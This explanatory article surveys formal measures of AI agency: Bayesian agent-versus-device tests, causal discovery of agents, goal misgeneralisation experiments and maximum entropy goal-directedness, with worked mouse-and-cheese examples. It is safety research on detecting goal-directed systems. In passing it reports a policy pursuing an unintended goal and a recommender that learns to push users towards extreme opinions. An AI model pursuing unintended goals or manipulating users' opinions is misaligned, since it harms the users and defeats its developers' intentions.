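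Guessing would score 138.6 on the random path, so neither hypothesis explains it. The posterior for the device hypothesis is still 0.92, because that hypothesis fits slightly less badly than the agent hypothesis. The posterior compares the two hypotheses and does not measure how well either explains the path, so a reader who saw only the 0.92 might think the observer had found a mechanism.

Orseau and colleagues had to extend the agent hypothesis to handle the path on which the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns away to another. The extension lets the agent change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Without it, the agent hypothesis's score worsens from 30.30 to 92.14, and the device hypothesis fits the path much better. The same path is therefore classified as coming from an agent or a device depending on whether the observer assumes that agents can change goals.

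Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but they think the temptation disappears once someone states the simple rule of turning when a wall is ahead. They may be right, but their calculation could not have shown that the goal of avoiding walls explains the path less well than the rule does, because it compared a suitable rule with four unsuitable goals, none of which was avoiding walls.

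### The stone, the thermostat and the Go network

Before the experiments, Orseau and colleagues discuss three cases informally, including a falling stone. The stone is a device because Newton's laws predict its whole path, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground would not explain why it falls in a parabola rather than along some other curve.

The thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

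AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive, but it seems much simpler to describe as an agent than as a device. A mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This judgement is plausible, but it does not come from the formula, because calculating the agent's likelihood would require knowing the best move in every position the network faced, and nobody can solve Go to that extent.

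### How much depends on the priors

The equal prior is the simplest assumption to change. An observer who expected only one system in a thousand to be an agent would see almost even odds of agent or device after observing the straight path. More evidence can overcome such a prior, but the choice of which devices and goals to consider has more lasting effects.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this point about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still go if it could only eat the cheese later. Each possibility corresponds to a different utility function, and the mathematics gives no basis for choosing one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept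 much of this, since they call their definition relative. But two observers with different lists of goals can still reach opposite conclusions and have no agreed way to decide whose list is better.

One way to avoid choosing a list of devices is to include every rule that a computer could follow. Orseau and colleagues suggest using Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives each rule a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. With this prior, if any computable rule describes the system, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as that rule.

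The device mixture limits how strong the evidence for agency can be, because some of its programs are interpreters, which take a description of a goal, work out the best actions and produce them. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, then for every agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to describe, there is a device of ℓ + *c* bits that makes exactly the same predictions. If goals, like programs, have weights of 2^−ℓ, the device mixture can never be less than 2^−*c* times the agent mixture, so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 2^*c* to 1. With a 10-bit interpreter the ceiling is 1,024 to 1, and with a 20-bit one it is about a million to 1, however long the observer watches. In a programming language with planning built in, *c* would be close to zero and the ceiling close to even odds. The interpreter must also include the environment model, which adds no bits to the agent hypothesis, so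 the ceiling is higher in complicated worlds.

Orseau and colleagues propose to weaken this effect with a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. An interpreter has to search for the best action, which is slow. An exhaustive search over 20 moves with four options each checks 4²⁰, or 2⁴⁰, sequences. If each doubling of running time halved a program's weight, that search would incur a 40-bit penalty. Devices that imitate agents by planning would then have little weight.

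The speed prior creates the opposite problem. Almost everything may look like an agent, because the prior penalises devices for computation but does not penalise agents for planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty on goals, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. For a 20-bit goal, this lowers the odds of the agent description by a factor of about a million. The doubled exponent is only an example, and no principle determines the right penalty.

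More data can also undermine a correct verdict of agency. A mouse might pass ten junctions on the way to its cheese and always take the wrong turn at the same one. The agent hypothesis treats this as random error at a rate of one in ten, so it still predicts errors at the other junctions. A device that can tell the junctions apart learns the habit exactly. After one trip, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of the agent hypothesis. By the fifth trip, the device hypothesis is slightly ahead, and after ten it leads by about 67,000 to 1, although the mouse's goal has not changed. The same reversal happens with any system whose mistakes follow a pattern, if the device class is rich enough to learn that pattern.

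### Two objections from Kenton and colleagues

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections, both about cases that the grid world does not include. They read the definition as a claim about compression, that an agent is a system whose behaviour has a short description in terms of a goal.

They point out that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal cannot shorten a description that is already very short. This follows from the formulas in the simplest case. If a mouse chooses once between left and right and steps towards the cheese, its behaviour has a likelihood of 1/2 under the agent hypothesis, because the average error rate is one half. The likelihood is also 1/2 under the device hypothesis, so the posterior equals the prior.

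Repeating the choice adds only limited evidence for agency. A mouse that sees cheese on the left or right has only four possible deterministic rules: always go left, always go right, go towards the cheese, and go away from it. If the observer compares the goal of getting the cheese with these four rules, weighted equally, the odds for agency never exceed 4 to 1, even after a thousand perfect steps. The device formula from the experiments gives about 26 to 1 after a hundred perfect steps, but only because it has to learn a separate habit for each position of the cheese, while the agent has a single error rate. The thermostat is a borderline case because it has the same structure, with two readings and two outputs.

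Orseau and colleagues could reply that the observer should stay undecided in such cases. That is reasonable if the observer only wants to predict the system. It is less useful to Kenton and colleagues, who want to find the decision-makers in causal diagrams, where a decision may well have only two options.

Their other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a system as an agent when its output is ideal by accident. Their example is the stone in the pipe. Whether the stone counts as an agent depends on how the observer describes it. If blocking the pipe is its only possible output, both hypotheses predict that output with certainty and the posterior stays at one half. If the observer instead treats the stone's size as an output with a thousand possible values, only one of which blocks the pipe, the observed size has a probability of 1/2 for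 an agent with the goal of blocking the pipe and 1/1,000 for a device that could have had any size. The odds are then 500 to 1 that the stone is an agent.

Much of this comes from choosing the goal after seeing the stone. If the observer had started with a thousand equally likely goals, each requiring a different size, the agent mixture would also give the stone's size a probability of 1/1,000, and the odds would be even. So a fair prior over goals keeps some accidents from being mistaken for purpose, but it doesn't help a plumber who was already thinking about blocking this particular pipe and then came across the stone. That coincidence really is improbable, and it counts as evidence of purpose under Bayes' rule.

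The objection therefore holds when there is only a single observation. The obvious remedy is to try a wider pipe, which the stone would fail to block. The formalism allows an observer to include such trials in the record but does not require them, whereas the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues defines agency by how a system responds to changed conditions.

### Later uses

Orseau later ran an experiment with Langosco, Koch and colleagues that does include changed conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies policies that remain skilful in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained one policy on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the policy avoided obstacles as well as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

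Their definition of goal misgeneralisation uses the two mixtures to test whether a failing policy is still pursuing something or is simply incompetent. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, this time with every accessible square as a possible goal. Some paths led to the intended goal square wherever it was. Others always led to the old goal square after the intended goal had moved, which is the grid version of running past the coin. The probability of agency was 0.9999 for both kinds. For the paths to the old goal square, the negative log likelihoods were 30 for a device and 14.1 for an agent. A third set of paths imitated a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when off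 that route. Their negative log likelihoods were 69 for a device and 72 for an agent, giving a probability of agency of about 0.07.

This shows that the method can recognise pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend, and that moving the goal can reveal a difference that is not visible in the original setting. But the researchers generated these paths by fixed rules, so the experiment shows only that the formula sorts clean examples correctly. They did not calculate the mixtures for the video game. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define, that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the framework.

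The test still classifies the misgeneralising paths as an agent's, although they represent a policy that no longer learns. A frozen reinforcement-learning policy can therefore pass this test, as it can pass Dennett's.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to reduce the computation needed for the comparison. They generate policies in two ways: by drawing random reward functions and finding good policies for them, and by drawing policies entirely at random. They define a policy's goal-directedness as how much more likely the first method is to produce it than the second. With equal priors, this is the same ratio that Orseau and colleagues use. Instead of calculating it, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

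They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that leave it in the same state. Policies with a reward to pursue tended to avoid these actions and to keep more states within reach. The simplification has a drawback. The random procedure is equally likely to draw any of the roughly one million deterministic policies for such a problem, so a simple reflex gets no more credit as a device than a meaningless jumble of moves. Orseau and colleagues relied on that extra credit to recognise wall-following as a reflex.

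Xu and Rivera also describe a measure that Kosoy proposed in 2023, which keeps the emphasis on simplicity but gives a degree of agency instead of a probability. Roughly, it takes the length in bits of the shortest policy that does at least as well by a goal as the policy being measured, then subtracts the number of bits needed to write down the goal and its environment. The score is the largest such difference over all goals and environments. A policy that can be written in a thousand bits therefore scores at most a thousand. AIXI, an ideal reasoner that no computer could run, scores infinity.

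For language models, the likelihoods cannot in practice be computed, but the formalism still indicates what would matter. A single good answer is like the stone in the pipe. The model has produced one text out of a vast number of possible ones, and that text suits the goal of answering well. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the observer had the goal in mind beforehand. A model in a loop takes many actions in changing circumstances, which gives many more chances to test whether a goal predicts what it does.

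The exact device description of a language model is its list of weights, which predicts the model's words as well as anything can but is extremely long. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits to write down. If this description saved one bit per word compared with the best goal, the model would have to write about 112 billion words before the list of weights became the shorter account. Until then, the goal would be the better explanation.

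## The causal definition: systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This definition depends on what a system would do if the world worked differently, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system did.

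*Discovering Agents* (preprint 2022, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023) turns this idea into a procedure. An experimenter intervenes on a system, builds a causal graph from the results, and uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and what goals they serve, without having to name the decision-makers beforehand.

### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse again starts in the middle of three squares, but this time it can't see the cheese and has to choose a direction based on the odds. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25.

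Choosing right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Choosing left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time. An experimenter can change the odds, the ice or both:

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
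|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that knows the cheese has mostly moved to the left switches to choosing left. It also switches to left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. If both change, it chooses right.

Kenton and colleagues model this with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, the position it reaches, and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which sets how it responds to its causes. The mechanism variable is the slipperiness of the ice for the position, the probability of the cheese being in each place for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice.

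At the object level, the arrows of the causal graph run from choice to position to cheese. The arrows between the mechanisms run the other way, from the ice and the odds back to the policy, because the mouse chooses based on the effects its choice will have. Most physical mechanisms have no such arrows between them. For example, the law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Researchers in causal machine learning often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when agents are involved.

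### Interventions the system can adapt to

An object-level intervention changes one outcome on one occasion, such as when an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it in the left square. It comes too late for the mouse to choose a different policy. A mechanism intervention changes the rule that determines outcomes, for example by putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten from now on. The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, so the experimenter can put it back in the grid repeatedly under the new odds, wait until its behaviour settles, and then record its policy. With a human subject, explaining the change is usually enough.

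Adapting a policy is different from reacting to an input. A mouse that can see the cheese follows the policy "step towards the cheese", which is best wherever the cheese tends to be. Moving the cheese therefore changes the mouse's steps but not its policy. To test whether the policy adapts, the experimenter would have to change something else, such as making the ice reverse most of the mouse's steps.

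### From experiments to decisions and goals

The first algorithm finds arrows by testing one ordered pair of variables at a time. The experimenter varies the first variable while holding all the others except the second fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second's probabilities change. The mouse's world has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

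The resulting graph shows that the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese odds, but not which of them the mouse cares about for its own sake. To identify that, Kenton and colleagues define a terminal edge, an arrow between mechanisms that passes two tests.

One test cuts a variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the policy still responds to that variable's mechanism. Cheese affects nothing else in this model, so the arrow from the cheese odds passes. The arrow from the ice fails because the mouse's position matters only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse had an even chance of cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to care about slipping, and its policy would stop responding to the ice.

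The other test cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects. Suppose the ice carried the mouse to the right whatever it chose. Moving the cheese would then give the mouse no reason to change its policy, so a mouse that had been adapting to get the cheese would stop. If the policy still changed, it would be responding to the odds for some other reason, and the algorithm would not count the arrow as terminal.

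A second algorithm uses terminal edges to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if one points out of it. A utility is something that an agent wants for its own sake. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm finds one decision (the choice), one utility (the cheese) and one agent. It finds no agents in a system whose mechanisms never respond to one another.

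### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions.

1. Each agent has goals of its own, and its decisions affect them and are connected through them. Otherwise the algorithm may merge two agents, split one or miss one.
2. Every agent responds in the best possible way to whatever the experimenter changes. A mouse that is slow to learn the new odds, or never learns them, looks like a stone.
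3. An agent always breaks ties in the same way. When the experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects, all choices become equally good. A mouse that switched idly between them could seem to be responding for no reason, and the algorithm would then fail to recognise its decision.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. If something else adapts in this way, the algorithm labels it a decision too.
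5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all. Suppose that the experimenter could vary the chance of going the chosen way only between 0.6 and 0.9. With the cheese usually on the right, choosing right would always be best, and the mouse would seem not to care about the ice.

Natural selection adjusts the colour of flowers to the eyesight of the insects that pollinate them, so the procedure could label a flower's colour a decision. The proof cannot show whether this is a mistake, because its fourth assumption is that only decisions adapt like this. A reader who doubts that adaptation amounts to agency would have to dispute the definition.

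Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, and they give two cases where it fails. In one, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching. The two share a single utility, so the algorithm treats all their decisions as those of one agent. In the other, one agent's decision matters to it only because of how another agent reacts. For example, a teacher who cares only about homework might decide how many gold stars to give for finished work to a pupil who cares only about the stars. When the algorithm tests whether the teacher would adapt, it holds the pupil's habits fixed, so the stars cannot affect how much homework gets done. It therefore labels the teacher's decision as chance, although setting incentives for others is a common way to pursue a goal.

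Detecting a decision requires much weaker conditions than recovering the whole diagram correctly. The model must include the goal or a variable on the causal path to it, the goal must matter enough to shape behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that call for a different policy and that the system can respond to. Under these conditions the algorithm finds the decision but may also identify decisions that aren't there.

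### The stone, the thermostat and the frozen policy

The stone in the pipe fails the test because widening the pipe would not change the stone's size. It still fails if a plumber happened to be looking for something to block that very pipe, a coincidence that Orseau and colleagues' calculation would count as evidence of purpose. But if the plumber had chosen the stone from a heap because it fitted, they would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the stone and the plumber's choice of it would together count as an agent.

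Suppose a heater changes so that switching it on cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement-learning policies in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once the developers freeze the policy, it can no longer adapt, so it is generally not an agent by itself. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, is not an agent by itself, because if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep making moves that were good under the old rules until somebody retrained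 it.

When Kenton and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers.

Including a system's creation process helps the definition cover dangerous systems, but it also lets in harmless ones. Langosco and colleagues' policy ran past a coin that somebody had moved and on to the end of the level, a kind of failure that safety researchers worry about. By itself, the policy would not count as an agent, because it would keep doing what it learned even if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the creation process, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness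 to it. But nearly every manufactured object has designers who would have made it differently for a different purpose. If people wrote numbers another way, engineers would have programmed pocket calculators differently, so a calculator considered together with its creation process counts as an agent too. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues find that if a modeller leaves out a thermometer's blueprint and considers only the finished thermometer and its accuracy, their algorithm labels the thermometer a decision that aims at correct readings.

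The definition gives a stricter and a looser test, and neither separates agents from tools in the usual sense. One of the researchers suggested in the forum discussion that there might be "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not just inherit agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant that fights for its queen probably would not. The researcher described these thoughts as half-developed.

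### A frozen model that learns from its context

Language models complicate the verdict on frozen policies. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, but the model can still change its behaviour in response to the text it is given. In their 2023 essay *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the highest category, learning from others, partly because people can teach them some things in a prompt.

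An example that Kenton and colleagues use for another purpose shows how their definition could accommodate this. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing two slot machines, and comes to favour whichever has paid better. They start with a graph of two rounds, in which the second round's policy depends on the first round's choice and payoff. Leaving that choice and payoff out of the graph produces an arrow from the odds of a payoff to the later policy. They then merge the two rounds into one, and their algorithm for identifying agents labels the choice a decision and the payoff a utility. The bandit algorithm's code never changes, but its policy counts as adaptive because it remembers results from one round to the next.

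The same derivation applies to a language model with frozen weights running in a loop. Suppose the model uses two commands to keep a website running, and the operators swap what the commands do. After a few failures, the transcript shows that the old command no longer works, and a capable model will switch to the other. If the transcript carries over between attempts, the model's policy adapts to the change in the effects of its actions, just as the bandit's does. If the software clears the transcript after every attempt, the model cannot learn from its failures and keeps making the same mistake. Whether a model passes the test can therefore depend on its memory as well as its weights.

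Freezing a language model's weights fixes its mapping from transcripts to commands, but this does not settle whether the model adapts, even if that whole mapping is considered its policy. The bandit's mapping from past payoffs to choices is also fixed, as is any learning rule described at a low enough level. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as one round, because adaptation can only show up between rounds.

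A model that answers a single question has no earlier rounds to learn from, but the experimenter can tell it about a change in the question, as with a human. Suppose a user asks for the best way to get to a station, and the model recommends the bus. Told that the buses are on strike, it recommends walking. In the second test for a terminal edge, the experimenter also arranges that nobody will act on the answer, and the model can tell. A model that was trying to get the user to the station would then have no reason to change its recommendation. If it still does, it is responding to the facts about the buses and not to the effects of its answer, so the algorithm does not label the answer a decision. The test can fail, since many honest people would also give correct directions to someone who was going to ignore them. They would break the third assumption by switching answers when neither would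 make any difference.

### One agent or two

Some reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3 for going left and 5 for going right. The actor goes right, and the actual reward is 4. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximizing only the predicted reward for the action it takes, so it scores 5. They model the critic as minimizing its prediction error, so it scores minus the square of that error, here −1.

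If the environment changes so that going right brings a reward of only 1, the critic learns to predict 1 and the actor starts going left. But if an experimenter fixes the critic's predictions at 3 and 5, the actor continues to go right whatever the real rewards are. Because the critic adapts to the real rewards and the actor adapts only to the critic's predictions, the algorithms find two agents with different goals, neither of which is to obtain reward.

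Treating the actor as a mere mechanism makes the critic the only agent, with accuracy as its goal. The standard analysis of incentives then wrongly concludes that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though the actor and critic together steer towards reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out this mistake in 2019. The two-agent model avoids it but does not yet give a better answer, because the standard analysis covers only one agent at a time.

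A coarser model leaves out the critic and all the predictions, keeping only the action, the state and the reward. In this model, the algorithms find one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. Roman Leventov, who commented at length on their forum post, prefers a third model with a single agent, in which the critic's estimates are part of the mechanism behind the actor's decisions.

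Simplifying a model in this way can change how many agents it contains, but Kenton expects that it will not change whether there are any. He had no results on this. If he is right, the procedure could reliably detect that some agent is present, which may be enough for a safety check. It would be less reliable for assigning goals to parts of a system, because in this example the goal of reward appears only when the two parts are treated as one.

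### A recommender that adapts to its users' opinions

A recommender system that is rewarded when users click might learn to push them towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt, who later worked on *Discovering Agents*, and colleagues proposed a remedy. The system would observe a model of a user's original opinions and be rewarded for the clicks this model predicted, not for actual clicks. In their diagram, the user's later opinions have no effect on the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change them.

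Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose developers fit them to past data in which extreme posts changed people's opinions and led to clicks six times in ten, while moderate posts led to clicks four times in ten. The system will predict more clicks for extreme posts and recommend them. If extreme posts had put people off instead, the data would contain fewer clicks, the predictions would fall and the policy would change. A chain of arrows therefore runs from the way users' opinions respond, through the predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. The system influences opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its reward for each recommendation never depends on the user's later opinions.

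If the predictions come from a procedure that does not learn from how users reacted, the first arrow in the chain disappears and the original conclusion holds. The 2021 diagram looks the same in both cases because it leaves out the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues infer that analysts can rely on such diagrams only when no mechanism except a decision's responds to another mechanism. This result is useful even to someone who rejects the definition of agency, because it identifies an error in an earlier safety argument and shows what a developer would have to check.

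### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents*, which two of them worked on, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They observe that one can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the description that has them. The two descriptions are arguably not equivalent, because a graph without mechanisms doesn't show what the mouse would do under different odds. A mouse that always goes right and a mouse that adapts have the same graph as long as the cheese is usually on the right. But the objection still holds if someone includes the odds, the slipperiness and the policy as ordinary variables, with all the same arrows, because they would still have to tell the algorithm which ones were mechanisms.

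A member of the Kenton group replied to a similar complaint on the forum by pointing to the bandit example. If the same situation repeats, whatever varies from round to round is object-level, and whatever governs all the rounds is a mechanism. This answer is reasonable for a mouse in a grid or a policy in training, but less helpful for decisions that people make only once, such as whether to emigrate.

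Leventov also objects that the repeated-game picture assumes policies change slowly. A person can drop a policy after a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. Events would then affect mechanisms directly, blurring the boundary between the object level and the mechanism level. The same problem arises when a language model changes its approach halfway through a task. Specialists have had trouble placing this boundary. Kenton and colleagues correct an earlier paper, which Everitt co-wrote, for drawing a policy as an object-level variable. Leventov sees the same mistake in the recommender diagram, where he thinks the model of the user's opinions is a mechanism.

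MacDermott and colleagues also object that the model has to contain a variable for what the agent wants. If the model leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. Abel and colleagues attribute this kind of dependence to agency in general.

### Degrees of adaptation and the cost of testing

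In Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, an arrow between two mechanisms is either present or absent, so a system either contains a decision or doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits poorly with Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees, and they propose a graded measure instead, maximum entropy goal-directedness. But the causal approach can also treat agency as a matter of degree. In a 2023 essay, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can adapt to.

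The mouse on the ice shows how this might work. When the cheese moves to the left, the best possible success rate is 70 per cent. A mouse that keeps choosing right succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and one that chooses left four times in five succeeds 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the time. Their shortfalls of 40 and 8 percentage points are a natural measure of how badly each has adapted. The original algorithm would find no adaptation in the first mouse and full adaptation in the second. It would also find full adaptation in a mouse whose policy shifted by one step in a thousand, if the experimenter had enough data to detect the shift.

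Gathering such data is the remaining problem. MacDermott and colleagues call the procedure theoretical rather than practical. Kenton guessed on the forum that its running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, though he had not looked into it closely. His estimate seems to count only the pairs of variables, but for each pair the algorithm may have to try every combination of values for all the others. With 20 variables that each take two values, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 combinations for each. Faster methods exist if the experimenter makes further assumptions, and using a model with fewer variables also helps.

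Testing a frozen policy together with the process that created it is harder still, because the experimenter has to change the environment before training begins and do a new training run for each change. This takes little compute for a mouse in a simulated grid but would take a great deal for a large language model. Telling the finished model about changes, or letting it discover them, takes far less compute but shows only how the model adapts without its training process.

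A member of Kenton's team, when asked about cost, said that the work's main value was conceptual. An experiment that could be run in principle makes an argument about agency more precise, even if nobody runs it. Leventov replied that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems, and the researcher conceded overstating the point. The recommender example supports the conceptual defence, since Kenton and colleagues found the flaw in the earlier argument by reasoning about an intervention that nobody had carried out. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the setting could also help their own measure distinguish real goals from accidental ones, because a goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may fail to do so in another.

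## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: a graded measure

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Like Orseau and colleagues, they start from Dennett's intentional stance, but MEG compares the goal with random choice instead of with a device, and it gives an amount instead of a probability.

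### From a goal to a prediction

We can't make definite predictions from a system's goal without also specifying how well the system pursues it. A mouse that always reaches the cheese and one that often makes mistakes may both want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that the environment allows. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it, which they call the maximum entropy policy.

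Choosing the most random policy avoids assumptions that the goal does not support. Suppose again that the mouse sees the cheese on its left or right, and that cheese scores +1 and no cheese −1. The mouse can reach an expected utility of 0.6 by stepping towards the cheese four times in five, whichever side it is on, or by stepping towards it every time when it is on the left and three times in five when it is on the right. The second policy has less entropy, 0.34 against 0.50, because it treats the two sides differently, which the goal of getting cheese does not explain. The first policy therefore represents the goal at this level of expected utility.

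These maximum entropy policies are the candidates, and the score is the margin by which the best of them beats chance:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over candidates π′ of E_π [ sum over decisions of ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *U* is the utility function, π is the system's real policy and *n* is the number of options at each decision. E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π. The first logarithm is higher when the candidate gave a higher probability to what the system did, and the second is the score of a random guess.

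For a mouse that steps towards the cheese four times in five, some of the candidates compare as follows, in natural logarithms.

| Candidate steps towards the cheese | Candidate's expected utility | Average log probability of the mouse's real steps | Margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.15 |

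The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. (MacDermott and colleagues give the winning candidate's utility as 0.8, which is actually its chance of getting the cheese, but their score is right.) A mouse that never errs matches a candidate that predicts every step with certainty, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that always steps left is just as consistent, but any candidate that favours the cheese is wrong about it half the time, so the best candidate is the random one and the score is 0.

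The score also measures the average evidence per run for the cheese-seeking hypothesis over the random one. An observer who saw four steps towards the cheese and one away had odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of cheese-seeking. The natural logarithm of 2.6 is 0.96, or about 0.19 for each of the five runs.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, which models a sequence of decisions, each attainable level of success has exactly one maximum entropy policy. This policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value of the action and β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the policy favours valuable actions. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour. For the 80 per cent mouse, β is ln 2, so the two steps get weights of 2 and 0.5, and the more valuable step has a probability of 2 / 2.5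 = 0.8.

The value *Q* is the utility at the current step plus a softened maximum over the values of the next actions, (1/β) log Σ e^(β*Q*). If two next actions are worth 1 and 0, the softened maximum is 1.31 at β = 1 and 1.00 at β = 10. The excess over 1 rewards keeping options open, since the policy must be as random as its level of success permits.

To find the best candidate, the algorithm starts from some β, works out the corresponding policy backwards from the last step, and compares that policy's expected utility with the real system's. If the real system does better, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers it. The search ends when the two utilities are equal, so the system's behaviour affects MEG for a known goal only through the expected utility it achieves. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19, although a detailed description of its habits would predict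 its behaviour much better.

### Rescaling, limits and influence

Doubling every utility or adding ten to each leaves MEG unchanged, because the policies that reach a given level of success on one scale also reach the matching level on the other. MEG descends from an established method in inverse reinforcement learning that lacks this property when applied to a ready-made utility function. For a mouse that never errs, that method assigns the mouse's actions an average log probability of −0.13 with scores of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with scores of +2 and −2, although the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

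MEG is never negative, because random choice is always one of the candidates. It cannot exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, which is ln 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two steps and about 13.9 for ten choices among four moves. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy for the goal. If many policies are equally good, following one of them gives a lower value. A goal that scores all outcomes equally fits every behaviour, but its MEG is zero, because the most random policy that satisfies it chooses uniformly at random.

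MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. If a mouse's steps have no effect on the weather, every policy has the same expected utility for sunshine. The only candidate for predicting the mouse's steps is then the random policy, which is also the baseline, so the score is zero.

### Goals that nobody has specified

An observer often suspects that a system is steering something without knowing in which direction. For example, a content recommender might be trying to influence users' preferences. In such cases the observer names one or more target variables, such as those preferences, and MEG is the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves.

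In the mouse and cheese example, MacDermott and colleagues need to consider only three utility functions: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. All others are rescalings of these. The first two give the same score, since reversing a goal is also a rescaling.

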